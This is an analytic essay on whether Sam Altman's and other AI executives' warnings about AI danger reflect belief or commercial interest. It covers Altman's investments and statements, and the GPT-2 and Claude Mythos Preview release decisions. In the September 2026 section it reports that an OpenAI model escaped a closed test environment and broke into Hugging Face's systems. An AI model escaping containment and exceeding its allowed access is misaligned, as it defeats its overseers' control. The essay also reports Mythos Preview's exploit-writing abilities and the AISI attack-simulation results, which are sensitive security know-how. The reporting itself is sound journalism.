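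Neither the House letter nor the attorneys general's complaint about conflicts depended on whether Altman exaggerated what AI can do. An earlier inquiry was more closely related to that question. In early 2024, according to the Wall Street Journal, regulators were studying Altman's internal messages to find out whether OpenAI's investors had been misled. But that inquiry followed the board's complaint in November 2023 that he had not been consistently candid with its members, so it did not start with his public predictions about AI either.

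Musk's lawsuit, which sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, didn't settle the question of self-dealing. On May 18, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject both of his claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, because the time limit had run out, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

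Because the jury never weighed the rest of the case, the verdict doesn't prove that Altman handled his conflicts properly, or that only a technicality saved him. The list of investments and Altman's testimony are still useful evidence.

### Executives who do own shares

Brockman has far more to gain directly from a rise in OpenAI's valuation than Altman does. He testified on May 4 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). His stake was about 3.5% of the company at its $852 billion valuation.

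A 1% rise in OpenAI's valuation, the measure Li used for executives' incentives, would make Brockman about $300 million richer. Altman would gain only 1% of the value of his stake through Y Combinator, which he says is worth very little. Helion's value would have to rise by about 18% for Altman to gain $300 million.

According to the House letter, Brockman owns a percentage of Altman's family fund and stakes in two startups that Altman backed.

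Anthropic's founders have large direct stakes too. Forbes estimated in 2025 that each of the seven owned roughly 2% of the company. If new shares had reduced that to 1.5% by spring 2026, each stake was worth more than $14 billion at the company's $965 billion valuation. Amodei has written that all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That would still leave each with nearly $3 billion, so the pledge reduces their financial incentive but doesn't remove it.

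Direct share ownership poorly explains which of Altman, Amodei and Brockman warn of catastrophe, though three people are far too few to establish a pattern. Altman signed the extinction statement without owning shares. Amodei does own shares and gives some of the starkest warnings in the industry. Brockman is a large shareholder, so he should be one of the most vocal if ownership were the main reason for such warnings. He is better known for giving money to a campaign against strict state AI laws, as one would expect from a shareholder who thinks regulation would cost him money.

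### Motives other than money

Altman has given several explanations for working without equity. *Sam Altman's Tangle of Investments*, by the journalist Mascarenhas, reported that early on he said he didn't need the money. NBC Connecticut reported that in December 2024 he said the job was worth more to him "than any additional money".

By the autumn of 2026, Altman thought turning down shares had been a mistake. He told Vanity Fair, whose parent company has a content deal with OpenAI, that most people don't think about the world that way, and called the decision "this big trust-destroying thing". He may be right that people have more trust in a chief executive who owns shares, and plainly wants the price to go up, than in one whose motive they have to guess.

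The interviewer, Mark Guiducci, asked Altman whether he did his job for power. He replied that this "would be closer to true", adding that no other job was as interesting or had as much impact, and that he hoped to leave a mark. People often describe their own motives flatteringly, so this less flattering answer deserves a little more weight than his remark to the Senate that he did the job because he loved it.

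His behaviour in 2023 fits the same explanation. When OpenAI's board fired him that November, Microsoft offered him a job running a new AI research team. Within days he returned to OpenAI, which paid him $76,001 that year. He later testified that he had been "willing to run back into a burning building" to save the company. Money from OpenAI can't explain his return. His outside investments might explain a little of it, since running OpenAI made him more useful to the startups he had backed.

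A desire for power can encourage hype, as a desire for money can. OpenAI needs a high valuation to pay for its data centres, and without them Altman would run a much less important company. A higher valuation also makes the OpenAI Foundation richer. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Altman can't spend that money on himself, but he has a say in what the Foundation does because he is one of its directors.

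Claims of danger may serve the wish to matter as well as claims of power do. Someone who wants to leave a mark on history has a reason to think, and to tell others, that his work could save the world or destroy it. But this explanation is hard to test because it would fit almost anything Altman might say about AI. Critics can check whether an executive made a cheerful announcement just before selling shares, but there is no comparable date to check for a wish to matter.

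Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's IPO shows how hard it is to read his motives. In September 2026, he said the company would not go public that year because of concerns about AI safety (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). The delay made Brockman and thousands of employees wait longer for an easy way to sell their shares. Altman had almost no shares to sell, and he gained more time before OpenAI had to describe his conflicts of interest to the public. He may well have meant what he said about safety, but he had less to lose by waiting than most of his colleagues did.

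## What Altman has said since 2015, compared with his interests

Altman warned about AI before he had an AI company to promote. Since then he has sometimes stressed its dangers and sometimes its benefits. The table compares his main statements with what he or OpenAI stood to gain or lose at the time.

| Date | What he said | Audience | Kind of claim | What was at stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
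| February–March 2015 | Superhuman AI may end humanity and needs regulation | Readers of his blog | Danger | He had no AI company, but soon wanted Elon Musk's backing for one |
| June 2015 | AI will probably end the world, after some "great companies" | A technology conference | Both | OpenAI was six months from launch |
| January 2023 | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" | Venture capitalists | Danger | Microsoft was about to announce a huge investment |
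| May 2023 | Senate testimony and the extinction statement | Lawmakers and the public | Danger | New rules could bind OpenAI or its rivals |
| November 2023 | The "best world ever" is coming | An interviewer | Power | The EU was finishing the AI Act |
| September 2024 | "The Intelligence Age" | Readers of his blog | Power | OpenAI was raising money at a $150 billion valuation |
| December 2024 | An AI takeover isn't "where things are heading" | Fox News viewers | Plays down danger | A new president was about to set AI policy |
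| January–February 2025 | "Reflections" and "Three Observations" | Readers of his blog | Power | A $40 billion funding round was coming |
| June 2025 | "The Gentle Singularity" | Readers of his blog | Mostly power | OpenAI needed money for data centres |
| July 2025 | "What have we done?" | A comedian's podcast | Both | GPT-5 was two weeks from release |
| August 2025 | Investors are overexcited about AI | Reporters | Neither | OpenAI employees were about to sell shares |
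| September 2025 | "Abundant Intelligence" | Readers of his blog | Power | OpenAI needed data centres, and Helion needed customers |
| April 2026 | Fear of AI is justified, but people should calm down | Readers of his blog | Both | His family's safety and OpenAI's reputation |
| August 2026 | The industry talks about extinction and lost jobs without explaining the benefits | A business podcast | Mostly power | OpenAI faced public hostility and a strong rival in Anthropic |
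| September 2026 | Humans could lose control of AI | Business readers and customers | Both | OpenAI had to regain trust after an accident and decide when to go public |

Altman making a statement near a funding round is weak evidence that he made it to raise money, because OpenAI has spent most of the time since 2019 raising money or preparing to.

### Warnings before OpenAI existed

In February 2015, when he ran Y Combinator, Altman began a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

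In the sequel, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked governments to regulate the technology. He wanted a new US agency and suggested that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. He also suggested that, past a certain point, developers might have to work only on computers cut off from any network and let outsiders review parts of their code. He wrote that superhuman AI could solve many of humanity's problems, but that this was "not the default case". He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" (Dario Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main rival).

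Altman asked the Senate for a similar agency eight years later. He had first proposed the idea before OpenAI was founded, so he can't have invented it to protect the company from competitors, though he could have revived it for that reason.

Even in 2015 Altman may have had something to gain. He was soon discussing a new AI lab with Musk, who had compared AI to "summoning the demon" the year before and later helped to fund OpenAI. Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, quoted in Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, alleges that Altman told Musk by email that they would "aggressively support all regulation". Altman's second post also called for a lot of funding for groups that followed the rules and researched safety, which could have included OpenAI. But Altman could email Musk, so a public essay on human extinction would have been a roundabout way to win him over.

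That June, at an Airbnb conference, Altman made the remark about the end of the world and great companies that plaintiffs later quoted against him. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that he also said he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety if he were President Obama, and that he had just invested in a company doing such research. The remark sounds worse without the proposal to fund AI safety.

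### How extinction dropped out of his essays

Altman made his "lights out" remark in January 2023 at an event for venture capitalists, in answer to a question about the worst case. He also said the best case was so good he could hardly imagine it. Microsoft announced its investment in OpenAI later that month, but the companies had been negotiating for some time, so the remark is unlikely to have helped much to secure it.

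By November he sounded much more optimistic. In an interview shortly before OpenAI's board fired him, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." Days before the firing, he told a panel of chief executives that current models were fine and didn't need heavy regulation, "probably not even for the next couple of generations".

Altman had already made the same distinction in May, so this was not necessarily a retreat from his Senate testimony. Humanloop, a company that made tools for AI developers, published a summary of a conversation in which he favoured regulating future models and thought it would be a big mistake to regulate existing ones. According to Obsolete, Humanloop later took the post down at OpenAI's request.

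In December 2024 a Fox News interviewer asked Altman what would happen if AI became smarter than people or decided to take over. He replied that society already knew how to deal with institutions far more capable than any one person. In 2015 he had written that superhuman AI would be like aliens.

The same month, he told the New York Times' DealBook conference that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less". OpenAI had a reason to set a low bar for AGI. Under its contract at the time, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI's board declared that AGI had arrived. When Altman used the term in "Three Observations" two months later, he added a footnote saying he did not mean to reinterpret the agreement with Microsoft.

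Altman published five essays on the future of AI between September 2024 and September 2025, and none of them mentions extinction. In "The Intelligence Age", he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). Two thousand days from then would be early 2030, and three thousand would be late 2032. The essay did warn that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource that people fought wars over. A reader who took that warning seriously would want more data centres built, as OpenAI did.

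In "Reflections", Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". He began "The Gentle Singularity" by announcing that "the takeoff has started". He also wrote there that the industry must first solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to act on what people really want. But his example of misaligned AI was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling, a much smaller harm than the end of humanity.

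### An argument for spending without limit

"Three Observations" contains Altman's most explicit argument for investing in AI. His first observation is that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it. For example, if the first step up in intelligence costs $1 billion and each further step of the same size costs ten times as much, the second costs $10 billion and the third $100 billion.

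On its own, this would be a reason to stop investing. If every step were worth $20 billion, a sensible company would buy only two. Altman's second observation, that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, does little to change this, because it concerns the cost of using old capabilities rather than reaching new ones.

The case for spending more depends on the third observation, that the value of each equal step grows faster than exponentially. If the third step is worth $300 billion and the fourth $5 trillion, it makes sense to pay for both. Altman therefore saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

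Altman supported the first two observations with measurements. For example, the price of a given amount of text fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o. He gave no measurements for the third, on which his conclusion depends. Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round. This essay comes closer to hype than the others because its claim went beyond the evidence he offered and his company needed investors to believe it. He may still prove right. OpenAI's revenue has grown very quickly since then, though its costs have too.

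Some of his other predictions have held up well. In "The Gentle Singularity" he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026. Altman said he had not expected this so soon.

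Altman was too optimistic about how fast businesses would change. In August 2026 he admitted on David Senra's podcast that after GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he said he had underestimated the inertia of people and of the economy. The admission was awkward while OpenAI depended on investors who expected rapid growth.

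### The remarks about a bubble

In August 2025 Altman told reporters over dinner that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that someone was going to lose a phenomenal amount of money. OpenAI was then arranging for its employees to sell shares at a $500 billion valuation, so his colleagues would have lost money if investors had become alarmed.

But the remark was a limited threat to OpenAI, because Altman also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time and said that OpenAI expected to spend trillions of dollars on data centres. An investor could conclude that other companies were overpriced and that OpenAI was the one to buy. The employees sold their shares at the planned valuation that October. *Sam Altman sometimes wishes OpenAI were public* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in November he said he would love to see people who bet against OpenAI's shares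 "get burned", so he evidently didn't think the bubble included his own company.

Within six weeks of the dinner, Altman published "Abundant Intelligence", which proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, or 52 gigawatts a year. He wrote that ten gigawatts of computing might be enough to cure cancer or to tutor every student on earth, and that with too little computing people would have to choose between them. The day before the essay appeared, OpenAI and Nvidia had announced a deal for ten gigawatts. More demand for electricity could also raise the value of Altman's stake in Helion.

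### An appeal for calm, then a complaint

On April 10, 2026, hours after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman wrote a blog post about the attack. In it he called the fear and anxiety about AI "justified" because society was going through perhaps its largest change ever. According to Fortune (2026), he also wrote that technological progress would make the future "unbelievably good". He asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" while debating AI.

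Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objected in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* that Altman and his fellow executives had themselves spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. Newton also pointed out that Altman's post called for democracy to remain more powerful than companies, while OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill to limit its liability. Under the bill, a developer that published safety reports would not be liable for serious harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

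Newton is right that OpenAI's lobbying fits badly with the post. But the appeal for calm is a poor example of public relations, because anyone whose house had just been firebombed might have written it. Altman also didn't take back his warnings to make the company look better.

According to Platformer, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in a memo that same week that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. "Our positive message will win over time," she wrote. Altman made the same accusation that spring when he called Anthropic's warnings "fear-based marketing". Dresser was trying to motivate employees and may have expected the memo to leak. Even so, the person in charge of OpenAI's sales thought optimism would sell better than fear.

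Altman returned to this theme on Senra's podcast in August. He said AI developers had spent years talking about extinction and vanishing jobs but had "not as a field done a very good job" of explaining the benefits, or how to reduce the harms. According to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*, he parodied the industry's message as a letter beginning "dear peasants", and many listeners thought he was mocking Anthropic. He wanted companies to offer people more power and freedom instead, including the chance to start small businesses.

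In the same interview he also named two fears of his own, that humans might lose control of AI and that efforts to prevent this might give too much power to a few companies or people. So his complaint was about emphasis, and the emphasis he preferred would suit a company trying to win customers and find sites for data centres.

### The September 2026 interviews

Altman talked about danger much more the following month. In July, an OpenAI model had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Reports then emerged that OpenAI's agents had turned up on other websites. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might kill everyone, and Anthropic's head of alignment put the chance of extinction above one in ten.

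Three days later, Altman gave an interview to Alyson Shontell, the editor of Fortune. *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face episode a wake-up call that had changed OpenAI's safeguards more than any other event. He said a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and insisted that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and never would. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that he also said he would have no problem standing up to investors if he needed to pause or stop development.

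Calling a 10% risk unacceptable doesn't reveal how high Altman thinks the risk is. Shontell also notes that he was careful to say that Astra, the model OpenAI had launched that month, was not an existential danger. Such a warning suits a company with a product to sell, because it makes future models sound frightening and the current one safe. It may also be accurate, since people can reasonably worry about a more capable model without thinking that today's could kill everyone.

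On September 15, Altman spoke at Dreamforce, a conference held by the business software company Salesforce. Headlines quoted him as saying that the world was "right to be afraid". *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says* (Constantin, 2026) includes his preceding sentence, which described the fear that some AI companies could gain too much power over the economy and over what people believe. He was referring to that fear, not to fear of extinction, though elsewhere in the conversation he named a "loss of control accident" as one of two big challenges.

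Altman's warning about concentrated power was partly about himself, since OpenAI is one of the few companies people might fear. It also resembled Dresser's criticism of Anthropic. But Altman had not always welcomed more competition. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, he suggested releasing a small model that people could run on their own computers. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in Musk's lawsuit and is quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

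### Why OpenAI delayed its IPO

In the Fortune interview, Altman also ruled out an IPO in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". He said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, also cites an earlier explanation from the New York Times, which reported on June 25 that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay until 2027, largely because shares in Musk's SpaceX had jumped and then quickly tumbled after its $85 billion IPO. Markets in general were also unsettled.

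OpenAI was therefore already considering a delay when its model broke into Hugging Face in July, so that accident and the alarm that followed can't have been the original reason. They could have become another reason, or led OpenAI to make a decision it had not yet made.

Altman had already given this explanation in June 2023, when he said that OpenAI would not go public soon because he might have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would dislike (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*). He also had a personal reason to wait. *Sam Altman was '0%' excited to be a CEO* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he described himself as "0%" excited about running a public company.

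Waiting could delay $35 billion of Amazon's investment, but an IPO in a falling market would also be expensive. Safety and the share price were both reasons to wait, and safety was the more flattering one to give. Altman's explanation would be much more convincing if OpenAI had waited while markets were booming.

### Do executives talk less about extinction as their companies grow?

In December 2024, Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* that AI executives play down the risk as their companies grow. His evidence was the change in what Altman said between 2015 and "The Intelligence Age", and a milder change in what Amodei said. Lovely thought that a growing company comes under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, and that fear of regulation probably matters most. He also pointed out that the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon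 and Nvidia, some of the most successful companies in the world, dismissed or ignored the risk of extinction, which he would not expect if frightening people were good for business.

One comment under the article suggests that talking about extinction may help a small company attract staff and attention, then become a burden once the company has both. This explanation is friendlier to the critics because it would account for the same decline without assuming that the early warnings were sincere.

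Lovely's pattern held for Altman's essays until late 2025, but it doesn't fit what he said in September 2026. By then OpenAI was worth more than five times as much as when Lovely wrote, and Altman was discussing the end of humanity with a business magazine. Amodei changed even more. In November 2024 he said that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down", but in September 2026, when Anthropic was many times larger, he called on the whole industry to slow down.

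The weeks between Senra's podcast and the Fortune interview are especially informative because OpenAI was no bigger in September than in August, and both audiences were interested in business. Altman had also already known about the Hugging Face accident for weeks when he complained about the industry's gloomy message. The biggest change was that the public had become alarmed and interviewers were asking about extinction. More reports of misbehaving agents had also come out, so he may have become more worried himself.

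Lovely's explanation can still be right despite this if size is only one of the pressures on an executive. In 2024, few readers complained when Altman wrote about the future without mentioning extinction. After an accident and a famous resignation, leaving it out would have looked evasive.

### Three explanations for the changes

While OpenAI's valuation rose from $150 billion to $500 billion, Altman published five essays that didn't mention extinction. If his warnings were promotion, he should have warned most during this period, when OpenAI most needed buyers for its shares and products. Promotion explains his claims about AI's power much better, especially his argument for ever-growing investment and his call for a gigawatt a week.

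Altman has promoted a company he partly owned. In July 2022 he wrote on his blog that Helion was on pace to produce, by 2024, more energy from fusion than it put in, and then listed its job openings. Helion missed that target. He had told readers about his investment the year before, and he may have believed the forecast, since he kept his money in the company. But the missed forecast shows that he can be too optimistic about a business in which he has a large stake.

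If Altman is saying what he believes, he should tell everyone roughly the same thing and change his mind when the evidence changes. His 2015 posts and the Humanloop conversation fit this well. He told TIME, while OpenAI still capped its investors' profits, that he was "very optimistic and prepared for things to go super wrong at any point". Someone with that outlook could honestly talk about "lights out" when asked for the worst case and the "best world ever" when asked what he expects.

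The change since 2015, when Altman thought a good outcome was not the default, is harder to explain by sincere belief. By November 2023 he expected things to go very well, although nobody had solved the problems he had listed. ChatGPT had proved fairly easy to control, which might have reassured him. Lovely accepts that Altman's views may really have changed, but thinks it would be a grave mistake to infer from controllable chatbots that anyone can control a superintelligence.

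The third explanation is that Altman fits his message to his audience. If so, he should tell different audiences different things at about the same time. In June 2025 he wrote on his blog that the singularity would be gentle. The next month he told the comedian Theo Von that "no one knows what happens next" and compared his work to the Manhattan Project, as Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*. In May 2023 he asked senators for a licensing agency, and six months later he told chief executives that AI didn't need heavy regulation yet.

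These contrasts are less striking than they look, because interviewers choose the questions, and "The Gentle Singularity" also mentioned risks. The explanation can also be made to fit opposite statements. Altman told the customers at Dreamforce about a possible loss of control, and a critic can say that they wanted candour after the accident. If he had reassured them instead, a critic could have said that he was telling them what they wanted to hear. A proper test would require writing down what each audience wants before he speaks.

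Altman has probably believed since 2015 that AI will be extremely powerful and could go terribly wrong, and he probably emphasises whichever of these ideas suits the occasion. Money seems to influence what he says about AI's power more than what he says about its danger.

### Disputes about his candour

This answer depends partly on his word, and some former colleagues don't trust it. When the board fired him in 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had accused him in a memo of "a consistent pattern of lying", and confirmed this in a 2025 deposition. According to the NonZero Newsletter, a long New Yorker profile published in April 2026 contained many anonymous accounts of duplicity.

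Other evidence is more favourable to him. Sutskever said publicly within days that he regretted his part in the firing, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, found a breakdown of trust but concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or what OpenAI had told investors. Altman called the New Yorker article "incendiary". In "Reflections" he described his firing as "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included".

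Most of these accusations concern what Altman told colleagues about one another and about how the company was run. They are a reason to prefer documents to his assurances when he explains a decision such as the IPO delay. They have much less bearing on whether AI is dangerous, a claim that he and many others made in 2015 and make now.

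## Models held back as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

An AI company makes its strongest claim that a model is dangerous when it refuses to sell or publish the model because of what people might do with it. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote text. Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Critics accused both companies of seeking publicity. Three of the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic.

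### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue an opening sentence or two for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts and spam. The company therefore withheld the training data, the code, and the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It published a version about 8% of that size.

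The evidence showed that GPT-2 wrote well for its time, but not that it was dangerous. OpenAI published scores on standard language tests and some hand-picked sample texts. It admitted that the model produced reasonable text only about half the time even on familiar topics, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI did not report testing whether readers believed the model's fake articles. It called its decision to hold the model back an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and expected some researchers to be able to build a copy.

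Few outsiders could try the full model at first. The Next Web reported that Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen it but no researchers he knew of had. In May, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing a model about a quarter of the full size that month and one half the full size in August. It also gave selected partners access to the larger versions. By August the partners included four universities and institutes, which were studying whether GPT-2 could fool readers, help extremists, reproduce social biases or escape detection.

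### "Publicity stunt"

François Chollet, who created the widely used AI programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision to withhold GPT-2 irresponsible fear-mongering and a publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Some said GPT-2 was nothing special and the press should not be covering it. Others saw no reason to withhold it except to get media attention.

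Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, objected for a different reason. She thought secrecy would hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious people, who could reproduce the model from OpenAI's own paper. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they weren't highly confident that people would do more good than harm with GPT-2.

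OpenAI got attention for withholding GPT-2, and its announcement also mentioned that it was hiring. But in February 2019 it was still a nonprofit with no product to sell, so neither the publicity nor the delay could affect sales. The publicity may have helped soon afterwards, when OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in March and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Nobody has shown that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 with either of these in mind.

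### Nine months of looking for misuse

OpenAI published a follow-up in August 2019, and some of its findings supported the original fears. In an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute later showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for several ideologies.

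Other findings suggested that withholding GPT-2 achieved little. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University master's graduate who had built an open copy, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model did more to slow work on countermeasures than to prevent copying. Models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for detecting the text they produced.

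In November, OpenAI released the full model. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the half-size model's, rating them 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. Detection was still a problem, because OpenAI's own detector missed about 5% of the full model's output.

The lack of misuse before November is weak evidence that GPT-2 was harmless, because most people had only the smaller versions. Stronger evidence is that no large-scale GPT-2 propaganda came to light afterwards, when anyone could download the full model. People who want to spread lies can write them by hand, and a model that needed several attempts to produce a good page saved them little work.

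It was reasonable for OpenAI to wait nine months to avoid even a small chance of serious and irreversible harm. It could publish the model later if the fears proved groundless, but it could never recall a model that people had already copied. The publicity is harder to defend. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had adopted a staged release for a similar model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release four years later.

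### Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that if such abilities spread to careless or hostile people, the consequences for economies and national security could be severe.

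To attack a system, an attacker must find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting its release. In internal tests, they were most worried that the model could go all the way from a flaw to a complete attack.

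Anthropic published much more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. It described several flaws that the software's maintainers had confirmed and fixed, including the two above. It couldn't safely describe unfixed flaws, so for many of these it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Changing even one letter of the document would change the code, so when Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written it by April and hasn't altered it since. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, its first for a model it wasn't selling to the public, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

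Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but wanted to sell models of similar ability once it had developed better safeguards.

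### Altman's bomb shelter

The announcement alarmed governments and companies around the world. Altman responded in an April 21 episode of the technology podcast Core Memory, where he appeared with Greg Brockman and called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" (Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, 2026). Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared the company to someone who says they have built a bomb and are about to drop it on your head, then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, provided they pick you as a customer.

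Altman conceded that there would be "legitimate safety concerns". But he complained that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and said that fear was probably the most effective way to justify it.

Altman's comparison is fair in some respects. Anthropic did build the model it was warning about, and it did choose who could use it for protection. But other people's mistakes had already put the flaws in the software, and other companies were close to building models that could find them. Altman was also wrong about who paid at first, because Anthropic gave participants $100 million of free use. After that ran out, Anthropic would charge them $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) they fed into the model and $125 for every million it produced.

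Altman had an interest too, because OpenAI was about to offer its own model with similar abilities.

### What outside testers found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had been testing AI models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built simulations of whole attacks. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and ends with the attacker in control of a company's network. AISI estimated this would take a human expert 20 hours. A second, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment.

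AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported stronger results in AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

| Model | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic's previous best) | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
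| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |

Opus 4.6 got through an average of 16 steps of The Last Ones, and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22.

These simulations were easier than real attacks on a well-run company. The model started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against good defences. Each model also made only ten attempts, so the difference between six successes and three could easily be luck.

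*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. These ranges overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, many people had thought the two models were equal because they relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one the partners had, or on tests too easy to separate the two models.

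Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding flaws than in exploiting them. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported rose to about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had just given the partners free use worth a lot of money, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much money running them. The security startup AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But knowing where to look is often the hard part, so this is a weaker test if someone had already pointed the models to the right piece of code.

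The best evidence for the sceptics came from curl, a data-transfer program that experts had already audited heavily. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite human researchers, although the model had not discovered any new kinds of flaw.

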